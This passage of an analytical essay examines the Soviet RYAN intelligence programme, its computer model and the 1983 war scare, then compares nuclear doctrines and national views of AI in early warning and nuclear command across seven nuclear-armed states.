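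Snyder cautioned that the evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous, that deeply rooted beliefs could still change slowly, and that the temptations and constraints of a particular crisis might matter as much as doctrine. The concept still spread quickly. By July 1981 the Hudson Institute (1981) had delivered a 498-page study to the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency that covered both American and Soviet strategic culture.

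Strategic culture overlaps with doctrine, ideology and national character. Doctrine is a government's or armed force's official position on when and how it will use force, and a new leadership can rewrite it in a year. Ideology is an explicit system of political belief. In the Soviet case this was Marxism-Leninism, which every party official had to profess regardless of their views on missiles. National character means the supposed psychological traits of a whole people, such as a Russian suspicion of foreigners. National character explains little here, since Soviet officers working in the same embassy disagreed about whether an attack was coming.

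### Is the idea circular?

Colin Gray, a British-born strategist who worked on American nuclear policy, saw culture as the context of all strategic behaviour. In his view, the people who plan wars learned to think within a particular culture and bring that education to every decision, so their behaviour is itself part of the culture.

Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist, objected in the 1990s that a theory of strategic culture can't be tested if it counts behaviour as part of culture. A state that attacks would then have an aggressive culture and a state that waits a cautious one, so no event could count against the theory. Johnston defined culture more narrowly, as a set of ideas about how normal war is, whether an enemy will bargain and how well force works. These ideas should produce a ranking of options, such as attack first, then defence, then compromise. A researcher can extract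 the ranking from texts written before a state made its decisions, then check whether the decisions fit. Johnston did this for Ming China, comparing the military classics that officials studied with the advice they gave about the Mongols. Despite their Confucian language, the classics ranked force highly, and Ming rulers tended to attack when they were strong.

Gray replied that separating ideas from behaviour is like a doctor treating body and mind as unconnected. That may describe fairly how people live, but it does not answer the objection. The claim "Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack because their culture fears surprise" is circular if the only evidence for the culture is that they feared such an attack. Johnston's method avoids this circularity, but a theory that ignored culture would also predict that strong states attack more often. A fair test on RYAN therefore needs evidence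 of Soviet beliefs from outside the programme and a comparison of culture with other explanations of the same events.

### What RYAN's officers looked for

The fullest account of RYAN is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The board read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews, all with American and British officials. The US government declassified part of the report in 2015. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles (2020) uses East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records and gives a different account.

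In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a KGB conference that the new American administration was actively preparing for war and might strike first. KGB officers abroad had always reported on American political intentions, but now they also had to collect strategic military intelligence for the first time. Staff had until November to draw up the requirements, and some officers in the field thought the requirements were bad because they had been rushed.

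The programme was based on the assumption that preparations for a nuclear war would leave traces. Leaders would have to move to shelters, hospitals would need blood, and rich people might try to protect their money. Moscow estimated that seven to ten days would pass between a preliminary NATO decision and the strike, which would give officers time to detect the preparations. The board lists some of the surveillance targets in the United States: the President's airborne headquarters, the Federal Emergency Management Agency, State Department officials senior enough to have relevant information, and movements of gold, jewellery and rare paintings. Officers in London had to watch banks, post offices and slaughterhouses. According to Chatham House, they also had to report whether the British government was paying high prices for blood or opening new donor centres.

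Miles describes a more systematic scheme in the files of the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry. It sorted the signs into four groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Political and military | full car parks at government offices; officials suddenly leaving dinners; protective suits issued to troops |
| Intelligence | more Western agents entering the Warsaw Pact; embassies destroying documents |
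| Civil defence | blood drives; shelter inspections; museums closing to evacuate their collections |
| Economic | large transfers to banks in neutral countries; mass slaughter of livestock |

In February 1983 Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, complained that the draft list of indicators was too narrow. The services did not settle the final list, which had 292 indicators, until 1986.

### How a model turned power into a score

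RYAN also had a computer model, which the board says the KGB developed in the mid-1970s and began to use in 1979. The model was meant to measure the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance between the socialist and capitalist camps, not to detect an attack in progress. Soviet theorists included economic strength and political cohesion in this balance as well as weapons, and they expected it to shift in their favour as history progressed.

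The database held 40,000 weighted elements, chosen from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, labour and natural resources. The program set the combined power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of it. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, reportedly received results once a month.

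| Soviet score (United States = 100) | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | desirable margin |
| 60 | safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | the score reported by 1984 |
| 40 | critical; below this, security could not be guaranteed |

Nobody outside the programme knows the individual weights, but an invented example with two factors shows how much they matter. Suppose the Soviet economy is 40 per cent as strong as the American one and Soviet military power is 90 per cent as strong. If the economy carries 70 per cent of the weight, the score is 55, which is below the safe level. If military power carries 70 per cent instead, the same facts give a score of 75, which is above the desirable margin. The score can also fall without any loss of Soviet strength. If American power grew by a third, a score of 60 would drop to 45.

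A score of 45 does not measure American leaders' intentions. KGB analysts added the assumption that a United States with decisive superiority might be inclined to attack. By Bayes' rule, a low score is evidence of an attack only if stronger states are more likely to strike. The United States had held a much larger nuclear advantage in the 1940s and 1950s without attacking, so the assumption needed justification beyond the score itself.

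The board thought a numerical model might have appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers, but it found the model's influence on the Politburo unclear. The KGB and the military would warn the leadership when the score fell to 40 per cent. A partly censored passage of the report also refers to a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of the score dropping below that mark, but the censors removed the introductory words, so the origin of this statement is unclear. The board had no evidence that anyone had connected the scores to military plans, and knew of no Politburo contingency plans based on the model.

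### Why alarming reports reached Moscow

In February 1983 Moscow ordered its London station to report on RYAN every two weeks, whether or not there was anything new. None of the political officers in London working on RYAN believed an attack was close. Two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken, and thought the station was partly to blame because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy demand.

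The board gives examples from March 1984. The London station read in a British newspaper about a cruise missile exercise at the Greenham Common air base and cabled the story to Moscow, labelling it "of strategic importance" for the first time in over three years. A junior officer sent a second urgent message after listening to the BBC. When the station reported a local campaign for blood donors, headquarters singled out the report for praise. Reports often arrived without context or a specific source, so a reader in Moscow could not tell a newspaper story from secret intelligence. Fischer (1997) adds in *A Cold War Conundrum*, a study for the CIA, that the KGB neglected its usual tradecraft when collecting this material.

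Britain holds blood drives all the time, and a station under orders to report them will do so in peace as well as before a war. The likelihood ratio of such a report is close to 1, so it should hardly change an estimate of whether war is coming. But if headquarters counts each report as a separate warning, the number of warnings still grows. Officers could also see that they were praised for a cable about blood donors and sent a reminder if a report was missing. The board calls the result a self-reinforcing cycle in which worried leaders demanded more reports, which made them more worried.

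People who use newer tools can make a similar mistake. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop in which participants played through a simulated nuclear crisis with AI support. Participants tended to trust the AI's output when it confirmed their views and dismiss it when it did not. This observation comes from group discussions, and the effect was not measured, but it matches how Moscow treated its stations.

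### The memory of 1941

Soviet leaders received warnings before Germany invaded in June 1941 and failed to act on them. The men who ran Soviet defence in the 1980s had lived through the invasion, and they referred to it in settings unrelated to RYAN. Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff, wrote in a 1982 book that surprise had played a role in the Second World War and was becoming a factor "of the greatest strategic importance". The following year he compared the United States to Nazi Germany. In 1984 his deputy, Sergei Akhromeyev, reportedly compared the situation in Europe to the weeks before the German attack. These statements meet Johnston's requirement that evidence of the belief come from outside the behaviour it is meant to explain.

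The memory of 1941 influenced RYAN in more than one way. The model drew its factors from the Second World War, but the factors that produced victory in a four-year industrial war are a doubtful guide to the danger of a half-hour missile attack. The collection effort aimed to prevent another surprise like that of 1941. Miles, however, attributes that disaster to a failure to react rather than a failure of intelligence, and tracking more indicators does not ensure that a leader will believe them.

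Soviet officers also expected NATO to behave as they would, a assumption known as mirror-imaging. They planned to use exercises to conceal their own mobilisation, and Soviet troops had entered Czechoslovakia in 1968 under cover of manoeuvres. When Warsaw Pact forces rehearsed a surprise attack by NATO, the attack always began from a large training exercise. A routine NATO drill therefore looked like the possible start of an attack.

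Yet the same beliefs did not lead everyone to expect a nuclear strike. In July 1981, two months after warning the KGB of a possible first strike, Andropov told Mielke that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". He thought the Americans wanted enough superiority to declare checkmate without fighting, according to Stasi records quoted by Miles. Andropov may have exaggerated in May to motivate his officers, or he may have held both opinions. Either way, Soviet leaders could interpret an adverse correlation of forces as a risk of blackmail as easily as a risk of attack.

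### Why American analysts dismissed the alarm

American analysts mostly took the Soviet warnings for propaganda. A CIA analysis from December 1983, released by the National Security Archive, concluded that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war. The suspicion was reasonable because NATO was about to deploy new American missiles in Western Europe, and the Soviet Union wanted to encourage the protests against them and damage President Reagan's chances of re-election.

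The analysts' mistake was to become too certain. In a May 1984 estimate, the intelligence agencies jointly said they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. They relied heavily on the absence of a general alert of Soviet forces. The board later objected that nobody had seen such an alert since the Second World War, so its absence proved little. Where analysts had no information about a unit's readiness, they had apparently assumed it was normal. In the same estimate, the agencies admitted that they knew too little about the Soviet leaders' state of mind and had been unable to examine in detail how Moscow had read recent NATO exercises.

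Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, found it hard to believe that the Soviets could fear an American strike, because he knew the idea was preposterous. Soviet leaders did not know that. American officials were mirror-imaging too, and their belief that their good intentions were obvious is as much a part of strategic culture as the Soviet memory of 1941.

William Casey, the director of central intelligence, sent Reagan a different assessment in June 1984. His warning staff had noticed that the Soviet Union had stopped lending army trucks for the harvest, switched tractor plants to making tanks and kept soldiers in service for longer. Casey argued that these measures were too expensive to be bluster. They were better evidence than speeches, since a state that only wants to frighten its neighbours has little reason to damage its own harvest. But they could not show whether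 Soviet leaders feared an attack that month or were preparing for a dangerous decade.

Opinion shifted after Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who had been spying for Britain, escaped to the West in 1985 with an account of RYAN. In 1988 American intelligence analysts accepted that the programme reflected real concern among Soviet leaders, but this judgement appeared in an estimate's restricted annex, which few policymakers saw. The board wanted future estimates to give figures for the probability of each plausible explanation and for the harm that could follow from wrongly rejecting it. In 1984 an analyst could reasonably have thought propaganda the most likely explanation and still advised caution, because ignoring real fear would have been more dangerous than mistaking propaganda for fear.

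### Did Able Archer 83 bring real danger?

Able Archer was an annual command-post exercise in which NATO staffs rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons by exchanging messages, with few troop movements. In 1983 it ran from 7 to 11 November. Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) uses a US Air Force report to correct an earlier account that gave the start date as 2 November. That year NATO tried out new release procedures and simulated moving its forces from normal readiness through several stages of alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with dummy warheads.

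The Soviet response was larger than in earlier years. The board reported more than 36 intelligence flights, helicopters carrying nuclear weapons from storage to their units, and a halt to nearly all other air force flying from 4 to 10 November. Some aircraft in East Germany and Poland stood at 30 minutes' readiness. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of the alert and advised against raising American readiness in response. The board thought his decision was correct but lucky, because nobody had told him how worried Soviet leaders might be. It concluded that American actions might unintentionally have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger", but acknowledged that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to judge. The National Security Archive (2015), which had fought for 12 years to obtain the report, said it showed that the war scare was real.

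Miles argues that no Soviet leader considered a pre-emptive strike. An East German briefing described the script of the Able Archer exercise in advance and noted that it did not reflect NATO's view of the world situation. The Czechoslovak intelligence report afterwards gave the exercise little more than a page. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting in September after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, but on 15 November it discussed domestic business. Senior officers and diplomats later said that they had not feared an attack, or had never heard of the exercise. When Stanislav Petrov reported a false alarm that September, the General Staff accepted his judgement at once, which suggests that it did not expect an imminent attack.

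Miles argues that RYAN could not have caused a panic because it was still a research project. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that the "central and fundamental decisions" about it had yet to be taken. This conflicts with the board's account of a model in use since 1979. The board may partly be describing a program that scored national power, and Miles a later system for processing hundreds of warning signs, but the public evidence is not enough to tell. In any case, the score of 45 is for 1984, so it cannot explain what happened in November 1983.

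Accounts also differ on when the alert ended. Miles says it ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to nuclear use, when a frightened state would have been most alert. The board says flying resumed after the 10th and the alert was over by the 11th, which would fit either fear or ordinary caution during an exercise. Part of the alert coincided with the anniversary of the Russian Revolution on 7 November, and missile crews heard that the holiday was the reason for the alert.

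Miles has the better case in doubting that Moscow connected Able Archer with a first strike. The claim that it did depends heavily on Gordievsky, who remembered an urgent KGB telegram that no one has found in any archive. The evidence against the claim is also limited, because the KGB's archives remain closed, an East German briefing is poor evidence of what a few men in Moscow thought, and retired generals have reasons to deny that they panicked. American intelligence also detected the air force measures independently of Gordievsky. Some Soviet commanders therefore probably took precautions against an attack that their leaders did not expect. NATO might have answered those precautions with an alert of its own, a danger that Perroots's advice helped to avoid.

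### Culture, bureaucracy or American pressure

American military pressure best explains why Soviet fears grew when they did. New American missiles threatened Soviet silos, no Soviet bombers stood ready for immediate take-off, and most missile submarines were in port. An American simulation suggested that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its war plans required. That would have worried even a planner with no memory of the German invasion in 1941. Soviet analysts also calculated that the Pershing II missiles due in West Germany would give Moscow about eight minutes' warning. They assumed the missile had a range of 2,500 kilometres, but its actual range was 1,800, too short to reach the city.

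American military pressure is a weaker explanation for the end of the scare. By early 1985 the fear was fading, even though the Pershing missiles were in place and the American build-up continued. The predicted attack had not come, Ogarkov had lost his post, and Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, who also believed in the threat, had died.

Bureaucratic incentives explain why RYAN produced so many doubtful reports and lasted so long. It still ranked third among the KGB's priorities in 1989 and ended only in late 1991. These incentives do not explain why it began, since the demand came from the top. A KGB station's wish to please headquarters also does not explain why the navy cut the launch time of its duty submarines from four hours to 20 minutes. Fischer adds that the Kremlin used the war scare for political purposes at home and made ordinary people more afraid.

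Strategic culture cannot by itself explain why Soviet fear of a surprise attack rose and fell, because the belief it describes stayed constant. The memory of the 1941 invasion was fresher in the 1960s and early 1970s, yet Soviet planners then seemed fairly relaxed about a surprise attack, and Soviet doctrine expected a nuclear war to grow out of a crisis. Culture is more useful for explaining the content of the fear. It helps to explain why analysts built a model from the factors of the last war and why they were suspicious of military exercises. Used this way, the concept is not circular, since its claims can be tested against the evidence, which supports the one about content but contradicts the one about timing.

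Predictions from national style had a mixed record too. Strauch (1976), in *Information and Perception in Limited Strategic Conflict*, expected collective Soviet decision-making to be more stable and conservative than American decision-making, which would depend on the President. But the board judged that by the early 1980s a Soviet leader with only minutes to respond might have ordered a launch alone. The post of General Secretary also changed hands three times in three years during this period.

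People inside the Soviet bloc also disagreed about RYAN. Kryuchkov was urging his officers to collect more data for it, but Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, called the programme a "burdensome waste of time". Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official in Moscow, observed that American warning computers had mistaken geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks, and saw no reason to trust a Soviet machine more.

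## Nuclear doctrine and national views of military AI

Soviet leaders in the 1980s feared a surprise attack, but their response to a computer warning of one would have depended more on their forces and nuclear doctrine. A government that plans to fire its missiles before incoming ones land needs to know within minutes whether an attack is real, while one that plans to absorb an attack and retaliate later can wait to find out. After the attack, it will need other information, such as who attacked and which of its own forces survived.

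### What each posture requires of a warning tool

Nuclear doctrines differ on when a state would retaliate and on what would lead it to use nuclear weapons at all. A state can plan to launch on warning, before incoming missiles land, or to ride out the attack, accepting the damage and retaliating with what is left. It can also pledge no first use, which limits nuclear weapons to retaliation for a nuclear attack, or stay deliberately ambiguous by declining to say exactly what might provoke it to use them. These choices can be combined. China, for example, could keep its no-first-use pledge and still plan to launch on warning, though a false alarm might then lead it to break the pledge by mistake.

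| Posture | What leaders need from the tool | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | a verdict within minutes on whether the attack is real | possibly a nuclear war | loss of the missiles they meant to launch |
| Riding out an attack | the attacker's identity, the damage, the surviving forces | low, unless precautions alarm the rival | bearable if enough weapons survive |
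| No first use | proof that the attack is nuclear | a broken pledge, if they launch before impact | depends on how many weapons survive |
| Deliberate ambiguity | an estimate of how grave a non-nuclear attack is and what it is for | nuclear use over a limited strike or a technical fault | a late response to a grave attack |

Doctrine also affects how engineers set up a tool. They can make any detector more sensitive, so that it misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms. A state that would lose most of its missiles if it reacted late has a reason to choose the sensitive setting, while a state with submarines hidden at sea can accept a less sensitive one. Two governments that bought the same software would probably come to configure it differently.

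Doctrine is a poorer guide to which tools a state wants. In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, a comparison of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, Saltini (2023) suggests that a no-first-use state would favour AI for early warning and accurate retaliation, while states that might strike first would also want it to speed up decisions. Saltini deduces these preferences from doctrine, but the comparison gives them little support because all five states want AI for early warning, intelligence, decision support and communications.

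### One missile under two doctrines

On 6 July 2026, China tested a submarine-launched ballistic missile, reportedly after giving the United States little notice, according to the Congressional Research Service. For the first few minutes, a test like this can look much like the start of an attack. In a hypothetical case, two states in a crisis with the same rival detect a single missile rising from waters where the rival's submarines patrol. It could be a test or the start of an attack on the capital.

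Before the launch, both states put the chance of an attack at 1 in 20. Their satellites report the missile at minute 4. Both think that report is 50 times more likely in an attack than without one, so their estimate rises to about 72 per cent. At minute 8, seven minutes before the missile lands, a radar indicates that it is coming towards them. If that reading is ten times more likely in an attack, their estimate rises to about 96 per cent.

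One state keeps most of its warheads in silos and plans to launch on warning. Its leaders think waiting through a real attack would be a quarter as bad as launching on a false alarm, so their action threshold (the probability of attack above which acting is better than waiting) is 80 per cent. The other state keeps most of its warheads at sea and plans to ride out an attack. Its leaders think waiting would be only a hundredth as bad as a mistaken launch, so their threshold is about 99 per cent.

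| Minute | Evidence | Chance of attack | Launch-on-warning state | State that rides out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | satellite report | 72% | waits | waits, moves its leaders to shelter |
| 8 | radar agrees | 96% | launches | waits |
| 15 | missile falls in the sea | none | has started a nuclear war | stands down |

The launch-on-warning state needs five minutes to launch its missiles, so its leaders have to decide by minute 10 and can consider both readings for only two minutes. Even when they follow their own rule correctly, about one time in 27 they would be launching in response to a test.

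If the satellite and the radar feed the same program and that program is at fault, the second reading adds nothing. The chance of an attack is still 72 per cent, below even the lower threshold, but the screen shows 96 per cent. This fault could start a war in the launch-on-warning state, whereas in the other state it would cause a frightening quarter of an hour.

If the missile is real, riding out the attack looks much worse. The capital may be destroyed, and retaliation depends on whether anyone with authority is alive and can reach the submarines. A state that relies less on its warning tools has to rely more on communications and rules for succession.

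### The United States

American declaratory policy, meaning what the government says in public about nuclear use, is deliberately ambiguous. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that there would be no formal Nuclear Posture Review and called the declaratory policy of President Trump's first term "very good". According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, the 2018 review said that the "extreme circumstances" in which the United States might consider nuclear use could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Under that wording, a tool that reports a cyberattack on warning satellites could contribute to a nuclear decision even if it detected no missiles.

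A state can change its nuclear forces without changing its published policy. Colby and Strategic Command's Richard Correll confirmed in 2026 that declaratory policy would not change, although the Pentagon planned additional tactical nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* notes that the two officials gave little indication of whether these weapons were for starting a nuclear conflict or responding to one.

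US policy also leaves the timing of a launch open. The Congressional Research Service (2021) reports that missiles from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and that submarine-launched ones might take half as long. It quotes Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, who said that the launch system was "designed for speed and decisiveness". In another report, the Congressional Research Service says that the President could delay a response, since bombers could leave their bases early and submarines might survive. It adds that, according to some analysts, prompt launch was the main option during the Cold War and the command system was built for it. The United States therefore has forces that could survive an attack and procedures for launching before it lands, and the President would have to decide during the crisis whether to wait.

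American officials call the prompt option "launch under attack". Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that the Defense and State departments use the term for a launch based on warnings from several independent sensors. The researchers consider the term misleading because the American missiles would leave before the first enemy warhead exploded. A foreign officer could easily take "under attack" to mean that the United States waits for warheads to explode before it launches.

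According to Saltini, the United States wants AI to give leaders more time to decide, improve early warning, transmit orders faster and track enemy forces better. Better tracking supports "counterforce", the ability to destroy an adversary's nuclear weapons. Schneider (2025), in *The Biden Administration’s Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance*, quotes official guidance from 2024 that keeps counterforce and rejects "a counter-value or minimum-deterrence approach", which would mean threatening cities or keeping only a small retaliatory force. American planners see software that finds mobile missile launchers as a way to limit the damage from an enemy attack, while the country that owns the launchers sees it as preparation for a first strike.

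Americans disagree about much of this. In August 2026 Colby reportedly wanted to give less weight to damage limitation, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study for Congress by Chambers, Warden and colleagues, describes how some people worry most about a launch on a false warning, and others about the pressure on leaders once an adversary has actually used nuclear weapons. More warning time helps with both, but a tool that speeds up the response could ease the pressure on leaders while raising the risk of a launch on a false warning. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Peters wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how crises escalate, but considers it too risky to reduce the human role in launch decisions.

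American officials stress the risk of accidental launch and escalation. Some specialists also fear that AI could make the country's own deterrent more vulnerable. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, which argues that AI and better sensors could expose American submarines and proposes supplementing them with road-mobile missiles. The evidence on American thinking is the best available for any nuclear state, but it has a large gap, since the current American AI Action Plan does not mention nuclear command, as RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, observes. RSIS also notes that China's equivalent leaves out military uses.

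### China

"Intelligentised warfare" is the Chinese military's term for war that depends on AI and automation. It follows "informatised" warfare, which depends on networks and the information they carry. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) reports that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is supposed to be developing both kinds of capability in parallel by 2027, its centenary, and that the next milestone for modernisation is 2035. Chinese writers expect AI to process data faster and more accurately, give commanders a better picture of the battlefield, speed up decisions and improve war games. They also hope to "overtake on the curve", meaning to pass the United States while military technology is changing direction.

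Most of this writing is about war in general. Analysts who write about nuclear forces are more worried. Chinese analysts fear that American AI could find China's mobile launchers and submarines, guide precise conventional strikes against them and improve defences against any missiles that survived. Yuan also finds some agreement among Chinese experts that deterrence will hold, because nuclear states can harden, hide and duplicate their forces.

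China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. Its November 2025 white paper on arms control describes a "lean and effective" force (quoted in the Miami Herald) and says that China is improving early warning and rapid response. The Pentagon reports that China is working towards an "early warning counterstrike", its term for launching before an enemy's first strike can detonate. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* notes that the white paper does not confirm this.

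The physical evidence for the Pentagon's claim is fairly strong. Erickson (2025) lists the main figures in the Pentagon's latest report: detection of an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds, an alert within three to four minutes, and more than 100 silos loaded with missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research organisation, adds that in December 2024 the PLA fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as an early-warning counterstrike would require. Outsiders cannot check these American intelligence assessments, but Su and colleagues quote a similar claim from a Chinese source. Yang Chengjun, a retired PLA Rocket Force officer, said in 2020 that China could react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before the enemy's weapons landed. The silos and Yang's statement show that China is acquiring the option to launch on warning,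 but they do not prove that its leaders have decided to do so.

It is less clear how China would guard against a false alarm. The United States requires two different kinds of sensor, usually an infrared satellite and a ground radar, to confirm an attack before it retaliates, a practice called dual phenomenology. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, searched Chinese military and technical writing for an equivalent and found few signs of one. Researchers at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy study why infrared satellites raise false alarms and propose technical fixes. Others use machine learning to merge readings from several sensors into a single judgment about whether an object is a missile. Merging can correct one sensor's errors, but it can also make a detection harder to trace to its source, so an officer may be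 unable to tell whether the satellite and the radar agreed.

Richter and Tom also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. The Chinese writers worried mainly about missed attacks, whereas American military analysts worried more about false alarms. More recently, an official report praised the director of a Rocket Force research office for removing security measures that slowed down command. This evidence suggests that Chinese engineers put speed first, but it does not show what rule a duty officer would have to follow. Richter and Tom concede that no outsider can judge this with high confidence. They would change their assessment if they saw evidence that merged verdicts were only advisory, that separate programs judged each type of sensor, or that Chinese leaders talked more about false alarms.

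Their findings seem to conflict with Yuan's conclusion that Chinese analysts have relatively low trust in AI for nuclear command. This may be partly because the two studies draw on different people. An engineer can be optimistic about software that distinguishes a missile from sunlit cloud even if a strategist doubts software that advises on retaliation.

Chinese specialists also disagree openly on some points. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel now at Tsinghua University, argued in 2024 that false alarms become more likely when all the major powers raise the readiness of their nuclear forces. Zhou was criticising American policy, but Richter and Tom read the argument as indirect criticism of China's too. A writer in the *PLA Daily* used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to warn against automated retaliation. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026)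 calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and wants both countries to consider AI's benefits. RSIS questions how much such opinions count now that Xi Jinping has concentrated power, and notes that the nuclear scientists who used to argue for restraint may have less influence.

China's leaders also have a political reason to care about control. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that China sees AI as a risk to the regime and the Communist Party as well as to international security. In its 2021 position paper on military AI, China warned of strategic miscalculation and damage to the global strategic balance. Any nuclear state could have issued that warning, but the concern for the party is more distinctive. A ruling party has reason to fear a command system that acts without its orders, even if the system never raises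 a false alarm. This fear could make leaders cautious about automation or keen on software that helps them supervise their officers, and the public evidence does not show which effect is stronger.

### Russia and Perimeter

Russia's doctrine makes the reliability of warning data an explicit condition for nuclear use but does not define "reliable". Its *Fundamentals of State Policy on Nuclear Deterrence* (reprinted in English by the National Institute for Public Policy, 2025) lists circumstances in which Russia might use nuclear weapons. One is the receipt of "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies. The 2024 revision extended this to data on a massed launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross the Russian border. In both cases Russian leaders could act on information about an attack before anything had exploded.

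Russian military writers call a launch during this interval a reciprocal counter-strike and distinguish it from retaliation after the enemy's warheads have landed. Su and colleagues note that outsiders have applied both "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" to the Russian posture. The doctrine also allows a nuclear response to attacks on facilities that Russia needs for nuclear retaliation, and to conventional aggression that critically threatens its sovereignty or territory.

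Russia has been more restrained in practice than this text might suggest. Ukraine's drone strikes on bomber bases and early-warning radar arguably met the condition about facilities, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons. The list covers cases in which Russia might use them, and a government that wants to deter has a reason to make such a list long. However, Saltini reports that some Western officials believe Russia might use a few nuclear weapons early in a war to end it on favourable terms. The official texts do not set out this idea, known as "escalate to de-escalate", as policy.

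Russian analysts regard military AI as necessary to keep up with richer rivals. Saltini reports that they consider it especially useful for processing radar data, where they think a malfunction would do comparatively little harm. This is surprising because Russian doctrine allows nuclear use on the basis of warning data. They also mention using AI to detect threats quickly, predict damage and plan retaliation. Some want AI throughout the command structure, while others fear that even limited uses could make a crisis less stable. Russian analysts write much less about ethics than their Western counterparts, but they generally agree that humans should decide on nuclear use.

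Russia also puts more emphasis on keeping its command system working after an attack, so that distant regions stay in contact and do not react separately. The evidence for all these views is indirect. Saltini's comparison of the five states lists what each wants AI to do, and all the Russian entries come from experts rather than official sources.

The Soviet-built Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", which is meant to ensure retaliation if the leadership is killed, fits this concern with surviving an attack. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow even after his own death has less need to launch on an ambiguous warning. In the hypothetical case of the single missile, such a system would raise the silo-based state's threshold for launching, because it would risk less by waiting.

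Perimeter might not reassure a rival. A rival that believes the system is fully automatic may fear that an earthquake and a broken cable could together look like a nuclear strike and set it off. If the rival believes that officers in a bunker still decide, it has less to fear from a technical fault and more from the judgement of a few isolated people.

The public evidence on Perimeter's present condition is poor. In 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, reminded Donald Trump how dangerous the "fabled 'Dead Hand'" could be. Pyne's *Debunking Trump's Claim He Rebuilt US Nuclear Arsenal* relays the exchange and a second-hand statement about the system by the commander of Russia's missile forces. Russia would benefit from such remarks whether or not Perimeter worked, so they are weak evidence about the system. Saltini found Russian experts discussing AI for the semi-automatic transmission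 of launch orders, which is close to Perimeter's purpose. No public evidence shows that anyone has added AI to Perimeter itself.

### Britain, France, India and Pakistan

Britain keeps at least one ballistic-missile submarine on patrol at all times, so it can ride out an attack and has little need to assess one within minutes. In its public documents, it seeks AI for planning, better-informed decisions and analysing data from many sources, and stresses the danger that adversaries will use the technology unethically. It hardly connects AI with nuclear weapons in these documents. A House of Lords committee was more direct in 2023, warning, according to Su and colleagues, that AI could threaten retaliatory forces and make an adversary more likely to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis.

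France has a similar force, with aircraft as well as submarines, and reserves the right to use it in defence of "vital interests" that it does not fully define. French officials want AI to compare intelligence from many sources and to evaluate courses of action. According to Saltini, they worry most that other nuclear states will depend on it too much, and French planning includes continuing operations without AI in extreme situations. French writing seldom mentions AI and nuclear weapons together, which Saltini attributes to French experts' view that the technology is immature and to the country's conservative tradition of debate about deterrence.

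India, like China, has a no-first-use policy, and some analysts think its forces are also moving towards quicker launch. Su and colleagues write that India now stores Agni missiles in sealed canisters, which lets crews keep warheads attached to missiles on mobile launchers. India has also reportedly negotiated with Russia to buy long-range warning radar. Both would suit launch on warning, but canisters also protect missiles and make them easier to move. Indian discussion of AI and nuclear weapons comes mainly from academics and retired officers, who emphasise human oversight and openness, so it is weak evidence of government policy.

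Pakistan has made no such pledge and has much less time. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, which used AI for guidance and target recognition, at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. According to Su and colleagues, this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to speed up its response with AI. The adviser had reasons to exaggerate, but even if the real figure is several times higher, no software could give a head of government time to deliberate. Pakistan would gain more from forces that can survive a first strike. It could also let lower-ranking officers decide sooner, but that would be more dangerous.

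### Are the differences cultural?

Saltini attributes the national differences to military culture, ethics, doctrine and civil-military relations. If culture were the main cause, states with similar forces in similar positions should often choose different postures, and a state's posture should change slowly even when its forces change quickly.

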